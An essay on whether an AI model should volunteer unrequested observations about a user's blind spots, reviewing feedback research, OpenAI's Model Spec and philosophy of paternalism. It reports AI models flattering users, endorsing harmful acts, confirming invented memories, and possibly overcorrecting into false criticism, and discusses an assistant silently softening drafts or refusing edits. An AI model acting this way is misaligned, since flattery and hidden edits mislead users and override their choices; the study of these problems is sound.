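Both studies found that people had some insight into themselves, on average and across groups. Many people could still have blind spots, but speaking up is less useful when some users already know what they would be told. In the earlier worked example, an assistant that told users like Ruth they were harsher than average would be right 68 per cent of the time. If half of the users it was right about already knew, only about a third of its remarks would be both true and new to the user.

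Hearing something familiar may still be useful. A user who half knows that she is harsh may have assumed that nobody could tell, or that it happens once a month. She would then learn from the count of 18 in 22 how often it shows.

### Does feedback improve what people do?

Kluger and DeNisi's classic review, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), combined 607 estimates of how feedback affected performance, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by .41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 66 per cent of people who received none. But in more than a third of the estimates, performance fell.

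Some of those falls must be due to chance. With about 39 observations per estimate, a true gain of .41 would look like a loss roughly one time in ten. But more than a third of the estimates showed a loss, so some of the feedback almost certainly did harm.

Kluger and DeNisi explain the harm by how feedback shifts attention. A person who learns that she has fallen short of a standard usually tries to meet it, which works best when she is thinking about the task. If the feedback makes her think about herself, she has less attention for the task and may worry about what sort of person she is. The results broadly fit this explanation. In Hattie and Timperley's summary of them, *The Power of Feedback* (2007), feedback that seriously threatened self-esteem had an average effect of .08, compared with .47 for feedback that posed little threat. These averages come from different studies, which also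 varied in other ways.

On this theory, an unrequested observation is a risky kind of feedback because it is about the user. Kluger and DeNisi's review can't confirm this, because it left out personal remarks unrelated to performing a task, such as telling someone she is harsh. It does show that well-meant feedback often backfires, and it offers a reason to expect trouble with remarks about character.

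Abi-Esber and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps, using a public-speaking contest with a $50 prize. In each of 102 pairs, one student gave a practice speech, heard the other's comments and then gave a final speech. Raters scored the recordings without knowing which came first. Speakers who received more suggestions about what to change improved more (*r* = .23), but neither the amount of praise nor the amount of criticism was clearly related to improvement. The number of suggestions was not assigned at random, though. Weaker practice speeches drew more suggestions and also had more room to improve, so the suggestions may not have caused the gains.

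Feedback from several colleagues comes closer to Ruth's case. Many companies collect anonymous ratings of a manager from her boss, her peers and the people she manages, and show her the results. The ratings often cover how she treats people as well as how much she gets done. In *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?*, Smither, London and Reilly (2005) combined 24 studies that tracked such ratings over time. After the feedback, ratings from bosses and subordinates rose by about .15 standard deviations, and ratings from peers by .05. A gain of .15 would move a manager from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

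Even that may overstate the effect of the feedback. Managers who score unusually badly one year tend to score better the next, with or without feedback, and raters who know that a manager has seen her results may look for a change. These managers also had advantages that an assistant's user would lack. They knew the feedback was coming, it came from several people who worked with them, and their employers expected them to act on it.

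### Which feedback people accept

Suppes and Iyengar proposed that people accept feedback about traits others can see and ignore feedback about traits that are mostly internal. They first tested this at speed-dating events with 551 graduate students at Columbia University. The students rated themselves on five traits before the event and again the next morning. During the event, each partner rated them after a four-minute conversation. The students never saw these ratings, so any influence had to come from how the dates went.

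| Trait | Observable? | Change in self-rating per extra point in partners' average rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | Yes | .20 | .05 |
| Attractive | Yes | .08 | .03 |
| Ambitious | No | .11 | .07 |
| Sincere | No | .09 | .07 |
| Intelligent | No | .03 | .06 |

Only the results for fun and attractiveness were statistically significant, which Suppes and Iyengar took as support for their idea. But the estimates for ambition and sincerity are slightly larger than the one for attractiveness, and they missed significance because they are less precise. The data show that people adjusted their view of how much fun they were, but provide little evidence about whether the other traits differed from one another.

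In a second experiment, 60 undergraduates read a short essay aloud on video. A week later they received invented ratings, supposedly from 27 students who had watched. Half received flattering ratings for charisma and friendliness and unflattering ones for intelligence, rationality and decisiveness, and the other half received the reverse. Self-ratings of charisma and friendliness moved towards the feedback, and the other three did not move reliably. Again the difference between the two sets of traits is less clear than this suggests, because decisiveness moved towards the feedback almost as far as friendliness did (.23 against .28), though that estimate was less certain.

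Since the ratings were invented, the experiment shows only that such feedback persuades people, whether or not it is true.

Suppes and Iyengar also suggest that how observable a trait is depends on the observer. Professors see students' intelligence at work, so students might have changed their view of their own intelligence if professors had given the feedback. By the same reasoning, Ruth may accept what an assistant tells her about the tone of her drafts, which it has read, but dismiss what it tells her about how sincere she is with her friends.

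### Is it good for people to see themselves accurately?

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown challenged the assumption made so far, that people are better off without their blind spots. They argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate how much control they have and are too optimistic about the future. They also argued that these positive illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. If they are right, an assistant that corrected Ruth's view of herself could take away something she relies on.

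The dispute is partly about measurement. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) point out in *This Examined Life* that people who rate themselves above others may be right. People who don't rate themselves that highly aren't necessarily accurate, because some underrate themselves. A study that finds the first group happier therefore hasn't compared illusion with accuracy.

The apparent benefits also depend on who reports them. Tenney and colleagues describe studies in which people who overrated themselves appeared to get on better with others by their own account, but the advantage disappeared or reversed when peers or observers did the rating, as one would expect if people who exaggerate their abilities also exaggerate their popularity.

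According to the same review, people who think too highly of themselves make a good first impression that fades with repeated contact. In experiments with job applicants, confident candidates did well until evaluators learned that their confidence was misplaced, while candidates who had judged their strengths and weaknesses correctly kept their standing. Robins and Beer (2001), in *Positive Illusions About the Self*, followed students through college and found that those who had overrated their academic ability lost self-esteem and interest in their studies. Colvin, Block and Funder (1995) found that young people who described themselves more favourably than trained examiners did had poorer social skills both five years earlier and five years later.

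Taylor and Brown's position still has some support, though. Tenney and colleagues also cite research in which overconfident people gained status because nobody could tell that their confidence was unjustified, and Bonanno and colleagues present self-flattery as a buffer against extreme adversity, including civil war in Bosnia. A grieving person may need a generous view of herself more than an accurate one. None of these studies removed an illusion to see what happened, and that experiment would bear most directly on telling someone about a blind spot.

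Tenney and colleagues' own study measured accuracy directly by comparing students' beliefs about 17 of their everyday behaviours with recordings made as in Vazire and Mehl's study. Each student's score measured how well the pattern of highs and lows in their beliefs matched the pattern in the recordings. For example, a student who thought she watched far more television than others but commuted less would score well if the recordings showed the same pattern. The average score was only .17, and some students' beliefs ran opposite to what they did.

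Parents, closest friends and romantic partners reported better relationships with students who had more self-knowledge (*r* = .33). The link remained after Tenney and colleagues allowed for how agreeable, attractive or intelligent these people thought the student was. Friends and relatives who judged a student's behaviour more accurately did not report a better relationship, so the students' predictability didn't explain the link either. With 77 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .5.

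This can't show that acquiring self-knowledge improves a relationship. Tenney and colleagues say that the cause may run the other way, with close friends and relatives helping people learn about themselves. That would support the value of being told, but only by someone close. The 17 behaviours were also things like typing, commuting and watching television, so Ruth could know very well how she spends her day and still not know that she is harsh.

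### Hearing it from an assistant

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people talking to people. The wish to know probably carries over best to AI assistants, since a user who wants to know if her emails sound rude has little reason to change her mind because the feedback comes from software. The benefits to relationships are the least likely to carry over. Le and colleagues' participants had been together for 15 years on average, and honesty may have helped them partly by making them feel that their partner cared enough to raise something difficult, whereas an assistant risks nothing by raising it.

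Ruth might distrust an assistant's motives less than a colleague's, because it isn't competing with her for a promotion. But a company runs the assistant, and she may wonder whether an intriguing remark about her personality is meant to keep her talking.

In *Proactive AI Adoption Can Be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) gave people written workplace scenarios in which help came either on request or unasked. People felt more threatened by unrequested help and were less willing to accept it, and they found help from an AI more threatening than help from a person. The participants only imagined these situations. The help was also with their work, and a remark about their character would probably have felt more threatening.

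By contrast, in Hattie and Timperley's summary of Kluger and DeNisi's older review, from 1996, feedback from a computer had a larger average effect than other feedback (.41 against .23). Computers before then mostly told people their scores, and a score from a machine implies no opinion of the person. This advantage may not apply to a modern assistant that remarks on someone's temper in fluent prose, because it may feel much more like a critic.

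The most relevant experiment on criticism is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

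The people in the study had brought up the conflict themselves, so any criticism was closer to an answer than to an unrequested observation. The study also measured what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. Still, it shows that people can be readier to make amends when an assistant doesn't flatter them, and that they may like the assistant less for it. A company that trained its assistant on ratings from users would therefore tend to train out remarks that helped them.

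## Does honesty require an assistant to speak up?

If an assistant tidies Ruth's drafts for a year without mentioning that they are harsh, it has told her nothing false. Some people would still call that dishonest, because they use the word for more than saying false things.

| Conduct | Meaning | What Ruth's assistant might say or do |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating something it has reason to think false | "You stay calm when people disagree with you." |
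| Misleading | Saying something true that leaves a false impression | "Nearly four in five of your replies are friendly," when she asks how she handles disagreement |
| Withholding | Leaving out something it could have said | Shortens a harsh draft and doesn't mention the tone |
| Volunteering | Saying something she didn't ask for | "18 of your 22 replies to people who contradicted you were harsh." |

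Lying and misleading are both deception. The misleading reply in the table is accurate, since 88 of Ruth's 112 replies were mild. But 84 of those went to people who hadn't contradicted her, so the figure hides what she asked about.

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe is false, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Someone could get around this disagreement by removing Ruth's name from the drafts, asking the assistant to describe the writer, and comparing the answer with what it tells Ruth. If it describes the anonymous writer as harsh when contradicted but tells Ruth that she is easygoing, it is changing its answer because she is the one asking.

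### An argument for a duty to volunteer

Someone who thinks the assistant ought to tell Ruth could argue as follows:

1. The assistant has information about Ruth that she lacks.
2. Ruth would want to have it.
3. Telling her would cost little.
4. If the assistant stays silent, she will go on believing something false.
5. Anyone who can cheaply correct a false belief that a person would want corrected ought to do so.

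Most people accept the principle in the last line for simple cases, such as a stranger driving off with his coat caught in the car door, but Ruth's case is less simple.

The assistant has information only about Ruth's drafts. It can count her harsh replies without knowing whether she is harsher than most people or already aware of the habit. She would probably want to know if her emails were rude, but perhaps not from an assistant that is wrong a third of the time.

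The claim about cost is the weakest. Writing the sentence takes the assistant no effort, but a false remark does Ruth some harm, and a company's policy for its assistant applies to every user. Suppose the assistant tells 100 users like Ruth that they are harsher than average. On the figures used earlier, about 32 of these remarks would be false, 34 would be true but already familiar, and 34 would be true and new. If the familiar ones do neither good nor harm, the policy is worthwhile only if a true, new remark does at least about as much good as a false one does harm.

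A count of Ruth's own messages is much safer. If 95 in 100 such counts were right, and half of the users given a correct count already knew it, telling people would provide about 47 new truths for every 5 errors. That would be worthwhile unless an error did more than nine times as much harm as a new truth did good. True remarks can also hurt, so the real margin is smaller.

If Ruth has a false belief about herself, silence leaves it in place, though speaking may not remove it either, since she can dismiss what she hears. The assistant may also be reinforcing the belief. If it softens each draft without telling her, her colleagues will reply warmly, and she will take their warmth as evidence that she is easygoing. An assistant that has done this for a year has a stronger reason to speak than one that has only corrected her punctuation.

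The argument therefore works much better for a narrow claim based on a count than for a verdict on Ruth's character. Even where it works, it is an argument about helpfulness rather than honesty, since a man who sees the coat caught in the door and says nothing is lazy or unkind, but not a liar.

### Honesty without full disclosure

On the opposing view, honesty forbids deception but leaves people free to keep most of their thoughts to themselves. One reason is that a person can always avoid deceiving others but can't tell everyone everything. An assistant with a year of messages could make thousands of true remarks about Ruth, including how often she misspells "separate". Honesty isn't a basis for choosing among them, so the assistant would have to go by what is useful to her, and perhaps by what is kind.

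Another reason is that the assistant invites Ruth to rely on what it tells her, and she is worse off if it is false. It usually hasn't invited her to rely on anything when it says nothing about a subject.

Defenders of a wider duty can point to friendship. A woman who learns that her best friend noticed her temper for ten years and never mentioned it may well feel deceived. That is a fair objection, but her feeling seems to depend on what she expected of him. She took his silence to mean that there was nothing to say, because she thought he would have told her otherwise. She would not expect that of a bus driver who noticed the same thing, so he would owe her no explanation.

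An assistant misleads a user by staying silent when the user has good reason to think it would have spoken up. Suppose Ruth told her assistant in January, "Tell me if my emails ever sound rude." If the assistant says nothing about a rude email in March, she will conclude that the email is polite. A company can create the same expectation for all its users by advertising an assistant that points out what they miss.

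A partial answer can also mislead. If Ruth asks whether a draft is ready to send and the assistant replies only that the grammar is fine, she will probably take that as a yes.

The case for speaking up is clearest when the user asks directly, because the assistant is then not volunteering an observation. Suppose Ruth asks, "I'm easygoing, aren't I?" and the assistant has seen from her drafts that most of her replies to people who contradicted her were harsh. Answering "You really are" would deceive her. So would "Most of your messages are friendly," although it is true. Even "I can't judge that from your drafts" is evasive, because it suggests that the drafts contain nothing relevant. A straight answer would be that she usually writes in a friendly way but was harsh in most of her replies to people who contradicted her, and that the assistant hasn't seen how she behaves in person.

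It is different if she says in passing, "I'm pretty easygoing, so just make this shorter." Leaving a remark unchallenged doesn't normally count as agreeing with it. But if the assistant saves the note "User is easygoing" and writes a month later, "Since you're so easygoing, he probably overreacted," it has adopted the claim.

An assistant with memory can also deceive users about what it remembers. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants personalise too much, includes cases in which a model confirms something about the user that isn't in its memory. Ruth might ask, "You remember how patient I was with Tom last spring, don't you?" If no such conversation exists and the assistant agrees, it invents evidence for her view of herself.

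### Why assistants lean towards praise

Assistants often give the agreeable answer because of how companies train them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI later said that this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Ratings also favour silence. Ruth can give a thumbs-down to a comment on her tone, but if the assistant leaves that comment out and shortens her draft well, she will rate the reply highly, and her rating won't reflect the omission.

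The largest study of the results is by Myra Cheng and colleagues, whose experiment on personal conflicts came up earlier. *Science* published the full version in 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the researchers put three kinds of prompt to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek:

- requests from existing collections of advice on personal relationships
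- 2,000 prompts based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where readers agreed that the poster had
- thousands of descriptions of harmful acts, some of them deceitful or illegal

On the first two kinds, the models took the user's side 49 per cent more often than people did. They also endorsed the harmful behaviour 47 per cent of the time.

The comparison with people has a weakness. Reddit readers also heard only one side, and they may be blunter with an anonymous stranger than a good adviser would be, so some of the gap could come from their being too harsh. This objection doesn't apply to the harmful acts, because nearly half is too many to endorse by any standard.

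More than 2,400 participants then chatted with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, some about a conflict of their own and others about a dilemma from the forum. The sycophantic model left participants less willing to make amends, but they preferred it and found its answers more trustworthy.

Participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, so they apparently couldn't tell when a model was flattering them. The wording may explain this, since the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It is hard to find a plainly false statement in that reply, so a rule against lying would not catch it.

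In an exploratory analysis in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the same paper, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This suggests that when Ruth drafts a retort to the colleague who questioned her figures, the assistant could mention that he may have to present those figures himself. That might soften her reply without any claim about her character.

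Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic studied how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to 2026 figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Many blind spots would also come up in conversations about relationships.

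### Does memory make it worse?

An assistant needs a long record to notice Ruth's pattern, but the same record may make it less likely to contradict her. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models 200 queries designed to test for sycophancy, once with notes about the user and once without. Without the notes, every model was substantially less sycophantic, though the models still failed about 30 per cent of the time on average.

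The model that graded the answers had the notes in both conditions, so it may have marked some answers as pandering to a belief that the answering model was never shown. That would inflate the 30 per cent and make the effect of memory look smaller than it is. But the test cases were chosen to bring out sycophancy, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used context from real users to study two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is affirming too readily what the user says or does, and perspective sycophancy is echoing the user's outlook. User profiles drawn from memory were generally associated with more agreement sycophancy. Perspective sycophancy depended on how well the model could infer the user's views from the context.

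There were two exceptions: memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles, and user context did not increase it in GPT 5.1. The GPT 5.1 result is more encouraging because it suggests that a model can use what it knows about someone without giving in to them.

A model may also misjudge the user's outlook. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models asked to speak for a person with an unusual mix of views could give stereotypical views instead. An assistant that knows only a few facts about Ruth might then try to flatter her by echoing views it associates with office workers, and she would get neither a candid answer nor agreement with her actual views.

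This evidence covers what models say when a user states an opinion or asks for a judgment. It doesn't measure how often models notice something and leave it out, which is what matters when Ruth asks only for a shorter draft. To count omissions, researchers would have to know what the model could have said.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026 and which is now organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves comes under a different value, human agency. OpenAI thus makes much the same distinction as the opposing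 view above. If its model has a reason to tell Ruth about her replies, that reason is mainly what the information would let her do.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not flatter people by telling them what it thinks they want to hear. A model can follow this rule fully without ever volunteering anything, because saying nothing is not flattery.

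*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on volunteering information that fits Ruth's case closely. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again, and one of its examples is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such points where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

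Other rules limit when an assistant should speak up. In *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared OpenAI's new Model Spec with the August version. It reports that the model must keep what users have said separate from what it has inferred about them, and must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

In the same article's example about memory, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order straight away ignores the earlier request, and flatly refusing gives that request too much weight. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

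These rules fit together well enough for a single email. If Ruth asks the model to shorten an email that begins "I have already explained this", it can shorten it, add a line or two saying that the opening may sound impatient and offering a softer one, and leave the choice to her.

The rules conflict over whether the assistant should mention the year-long pattern. Telling Ruth about it might help her understand and choose, which is what OpenAI means by agency. But the pattern is the model's inference, and she asked for help with one email, so the remark could easily become the unwanted lecture. The lava cake example doesn't settle the matter, because that user had asked for help with the habit and Ruth never has. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's is a good example of the difficult cases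 that are missing.

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec with their levels of authority. The rules against lying and sycophancy were at "user" level, so only an explicit instruction could override them. The rule "Highlight possible misalignments", about speaking up when a request may work against the user's own goals, was only a "guideline", which context could override. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* again described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can change.

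Under that ranking, if Ruth writes "Quick, just shorten this, I'm late for a meeting," the model can skip commenting on her tone because she is in a hurry. But if she adds, "That's polite, isn't it?", her hurry doesn't excuse answering yes when the message is impolite.

The meaning of "overstepping" has also changed somewhat. In the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the example was a user having trouble with a peer. The model could advise the user but must never message the peer on its own initiative. The new version also raises a concern about a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, a mistake it could make just by talking to the user.

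OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they follow it. The tests are meant to cover most of the document with a small number of examples, so a model could score well overall and still handle Ruth's case badly.

### Could the cure produce needless criticism?

Assistants trained hard against flattery may start finding fault to prove that they aren't flattering anyone. There is little direct evidence of this, but there are reasons to take it seriously.

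While trying to reduce sycophancy, the Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Those words carry no information about whether the user behaved badly, so the model may also become more critical of users who did nothing wrong, though the finding doesn't show how often that happens.

Another reason is the way researchers score sycophancy. *OP-Bench* uses questions built around a user's false or exaggerated claims, and gives a model 0 for fully sycophantic behaviour and 1 for complete resistance. The Reddit prompts were also all cases where readers thought the poster was in the wrong, so a model that contradicted everybody would do very well on both.

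Suppose 1,000 users who think they are easygoing ask their assistant whether they are, and 200 of them are wrong. The assistant contradicts 90 per cent of those 200, but also 20 per cent of the 800 who are right. It corrects 180 people and wrongly criticises 160, so nearly half of its criticism is mistaken. A test of only the 200 would miss those mistakes and give the assistant a score of 90 per cent.

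Needless criticism can be a form of sycophancy. A user who says he wants brutal honesty may be pleased when he is criticized, so an assistant that has learned to please him could criticize him for faults he doesn't have.

Companies can guard against making models too critical by testing them on cases where the user is in the right, and by counting false criticism as an error alongside false praise. The general advice prompts in Cheng and colleagues' study allow a similar check because they come with human answers for comparison. If a retrained model sided with users much less often than people do, that would be a sign that the training had gone too far.

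## Is an unrequested observation paternalistic?

If Ruth's assistant tells her, unasked, that she gets harsh when people contradict her, she might reply that she is an adult and can look after her own manners. She would be accusing it of paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding someone's judgement for their own good. The accusation could be fair even if the remark were accurate and useful.

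### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, someone acts paternalistically towards a person by doing or omitting something if:

1. this interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy
2. the person has not consented to it
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good

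An unrequested observation meets Dworkin's condition that a paternalistic act is done without the person's consent. Ruth hasn't agreed to hear about her temper, and Dworkin doesn't require her to have refused. If she had agreed in advance to hear such things, the observation wouldn't be paternalistic.

Under Dworkin's definition, the assistant acts paternalistically only if it speaks only because it believes this will benefit the user. Speaking up to spare her colleagues, or because the company wants her to keep chatting, doesn't meet that condition. Dworkin wonders whether the "only" in "only because" is too strong, since people often act for several reasons at once.

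Interference is much harder to see. Ruth can still send whatever she likes after hearing that 18 of her 22 replies to people who contradicted her were harsh. Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and the count seems similar. He also discusses a version of John Stuart Mill's example in which a man about to step onto a damaged bridge speaks only Japanese, so we may have to hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If we shared a language, we could just tell him, and telling people things is usually the alternative to paternalism.

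*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with a person's decision-making. A misleading remark could meet that definition, but an accurate count would normally help Ruth decide.

An assistant could deal with Ruth's harshness in other ways that fit Dworkin's definition far better. Suppose she asks it to correct the spelling in a draft, and it also deletes "I have already explained this" without telling her, to protect her reputation. It has made a decision about her message and hidden it from her. A company that banned unrequested observations as paternalistic but let its assistant quietly soften people's emails would be allowing the more paternalistic of the two.

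### Tsai's argument

Many philosophers have assumed that giving someone reasons can't be paternalistic. George Tsai challenged this in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). His argument, which he partly restates in a later chapter, goes roughly like this:

1. When people resent paternalism from someone they know, they object to that person's distrust of their ability to look after their own good, to the intrusion on something that is theirs to decide, or to both.
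2. A person can offer good reasons out of this kind of distrust, believing that the listener won't find the reasons or won't weigh them properly.
3. Offering reasons can also intrude on the listener's own thinking, for instance by coming before she has had a chance to consider the matter herself.
4. Offering reasons can therefore be objectionable in the same way as other paternalism, even if the reasons are good and the listener is free to ignore them.

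Suppose a woman tells her father that she has been offered a job abroad, and he immediately gives her five sound arguments against taking it. He hasn't lied to her or taken away any of her options. But she may feel that he doesn't trust her to think of the arguments herself, and she can no longer find out whether she would have thought of them.

Tsai's argument depends on its first step, which focuses on the attitude behind paternalism rather than its effect on a person's options. Someone who prefers Dworkin's definition could say that the father is merely condescending, not paternalistic. But people reasonably resent condescension too, so Ruth would still have grounds for complaint.

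Her case is in one way worse than the father's. She wrote every one of the harsh drafts herself, so an assistant that tells her about them suggests that she missed something in front of her, whereas correcting a date in her letter implies nothing about her judgement.

A more innocent explanation is that hardly anyone keeps a tally of a year's emails. If the assistant says "18 of your 22 replies were harsh", it assumes only that she hasn't counted. If it says "You don't seem to realise how harsh you are", it assumes that she can't see it, and if it says "You should apologise to Tom", it also assumes that she can't work out what to do about it. The assistant could base all three remarks on the same drafts, but the first gives her much less reason to feel insulted.

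An assistant may not have attitudes such as distrust. But Schroeder points out that groups and corporate actors can also treat people paternalistically, so we can ask why the company designed the assistant to speak up. An instruction such as "Users rarely understand their own faults, so point them out" would express distrust of every user, while "Users may find a count helpful" would not.

Tsai's later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, lists five factors that affect whether offering reasons is disrespectful. One of them is epistemic access, which is what the speaker is in a position to know. The five factors might apply to Ruth's assistant as follows.

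| Factor | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The tone of her work emails | Why her marriage is unhappy |
| Presentation | A count she can check | A verdict on her character |
| Timing | When she is about to send a harsh reply | While she is still working out what upset her |
| Relationship | She often asks it for advice about people | She uses it only for grammar |
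| Epistemic access | What her drafts contain | How she behaves at home |

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall describes a related difficulty with beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons and that they or others take as proof of their good judgement. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive, one who raises them openly is uncivil, and one who uses them without saying so is manipulative. Marshall thinks persuasion can still be justified, but that the person being persuaded may reasonably resent it.

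He is writing about politics, but his point may also apply to Ruth's belief that she is easygoing. An assistant that tells her "You believe this because it's comforting" is uncivil, even if its tone is polite. One that says "You're so considerate that I know you'll want to hear this" uses her flattering view of herself to get her to accept criticism of that view. Giving her only the count could still seem insensitive, but that is probably the mildest of these faults.

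### Replies to Tsai

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, similarly argues that Tsai's examples are paternalistic because of something other than the reasons offered. Galley thinks a persuader can go wrong by taking on an "authoritative air", expecting the listener to appreciate the reasons but leaving her no room to argue back. An assistant would do this if it told Ruth, "Look at the messages again and you'll see I'm right."

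These replies may well be enough to defend rational persuasion as an ideal. They are less helpful to a company, because in practice its assistant can speak at the wrong moment or in the wrong tone.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that persuasion can be objectionable, but holds that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. On this view, if Ruth has told the assistant to stick to grammar, a remark about her temper would be wrong even if it fully respected her judgement. If she hasn't said what she wants, the assistant has to guess, and in Abi-Esber and colleagues' surveys most people wanted to be told that their emails were rude.

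This view is easier than Tsai's to apply to an assistant, because a user's instructions are on record and nobody has to decide whether software can distrust anyone. But it doesn't cover the father in the earlier example, whose daughter resents his arguments even though she never told him to keep them to himself.

### Shiffrin on substituted judgement

In a 2000 essay on contract law, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or action for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because they think theirs is better. On her view, they need not restrict the person's liberty or aim at the person's good.

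Deleting Ruth's sentence without telling her is clearly substitution, and so is refusing to shorten a harsh email until she has calmed down. Telling her about the pattern is different, because she still decides whether it matters and what to do. Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* defends a similar account, in which paternalists substitute their own judgement for a person's about what to pursue or how to pursue it. He bases the account on three rational powers he calls recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, and uses them to rank how wrong different paternalistic acts are.

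The assistant may still be substituting its judgment for Ruth's to some degree. She asked for a shorter email, and it decided that her temper also needed discussing. She can easily ignore one sentence about it after the finished email, but opening with three paragraphs would largely replace her choice of subject with the assistant's.

On Shiffrin's account, it also matters whether the assistant's judgement is better than the user's. The assistant is better at counting emails, but in the earlier worked example its ratings of harshness were only a little more accurate than users' own, which is a weak reason to overrule anyone. Ruth also knows things about her office that the assistant doesn't, such as whether everyone there writes bluntly.

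Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes with how people pursue their aims, from strong paternalism, which also interferes with aims that seem mistaken. If Ruth wants to get on with her colleagues, pointing out her harsh replies helps her do that. But if she has decided that she would rather be feared than ignored, an assistant that told her she would be happier being gentle would be disputing her values, and a count of her emails is no evidence about those.

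But how she treats her colleagues isn't entirely her own business. An assistant that mentions the effect on Tom is speaking partly about his interests, so it has less clearly entered a matter that is hers alone.

### Epistemic paternalism

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman drew attention to what he called epistemic paternalism, which is interfering with people's inquiries so that they end up with truer beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury, partly because the jurors may judge the case more accurately without them. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended some forms of the practice in a 2013 book. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, sets out his definition, under which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it:

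- does not consult people about whether they should be interfered with in this way
- interferes with their freedom to inquire as they see fit
- does so, at least partly, to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them truer beliefs

The jury ends up better informed by hearing less, whereas an unrequested observation gives Ruth more information. Bullock also counts disclosure as paternalistic if the information is unwanted. One of her examples is a patient who would rather not know about a medical condition, and some philosophers defend a right not to know in such cases.

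Volunteering an observation fits the first and last parts of the definition, since the assistant hasn't consulted Ruth and wants her to see herself more accurately. Whether it interferes with an inquiry depends on what she is doing. If she has never thought about the subject, one sentence doesn't stop her from investigating it however she likes. But if she tells the assistant that she is rereading her old emails this month to work out why she keeps falling out with Tom, giving her the answer on the first day would interfere with that inquiry. It would also be interference if she had made clear that she didn't want to know. So an unrequested observation is epistemically paternalistic only if it is also unwanted or cuts short the user's own inquiry.

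An unrequested observation might be justified even if it is paternalistic. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference is justified when the other reasons that bear on it also support it or are neutral. Bullock objects that there is always a reason against it, because competent adults have a claim to decide whether others interfere with them. This claim, which Bullock calls personal sovereignty, therefore has to be weighed against the benefits.

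Bullock gives the example of Daphne, a pregnant woman who has taken a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease but no longer wants the result. Daphne grows anxious as she prepares for a sick child. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the trait, so her child can't have the disease. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm. That seems right, but an assistant's observation is usually bad news and less reliable than a genetic test, so the case for overriding a user's wish not to hear it would be far weaker.

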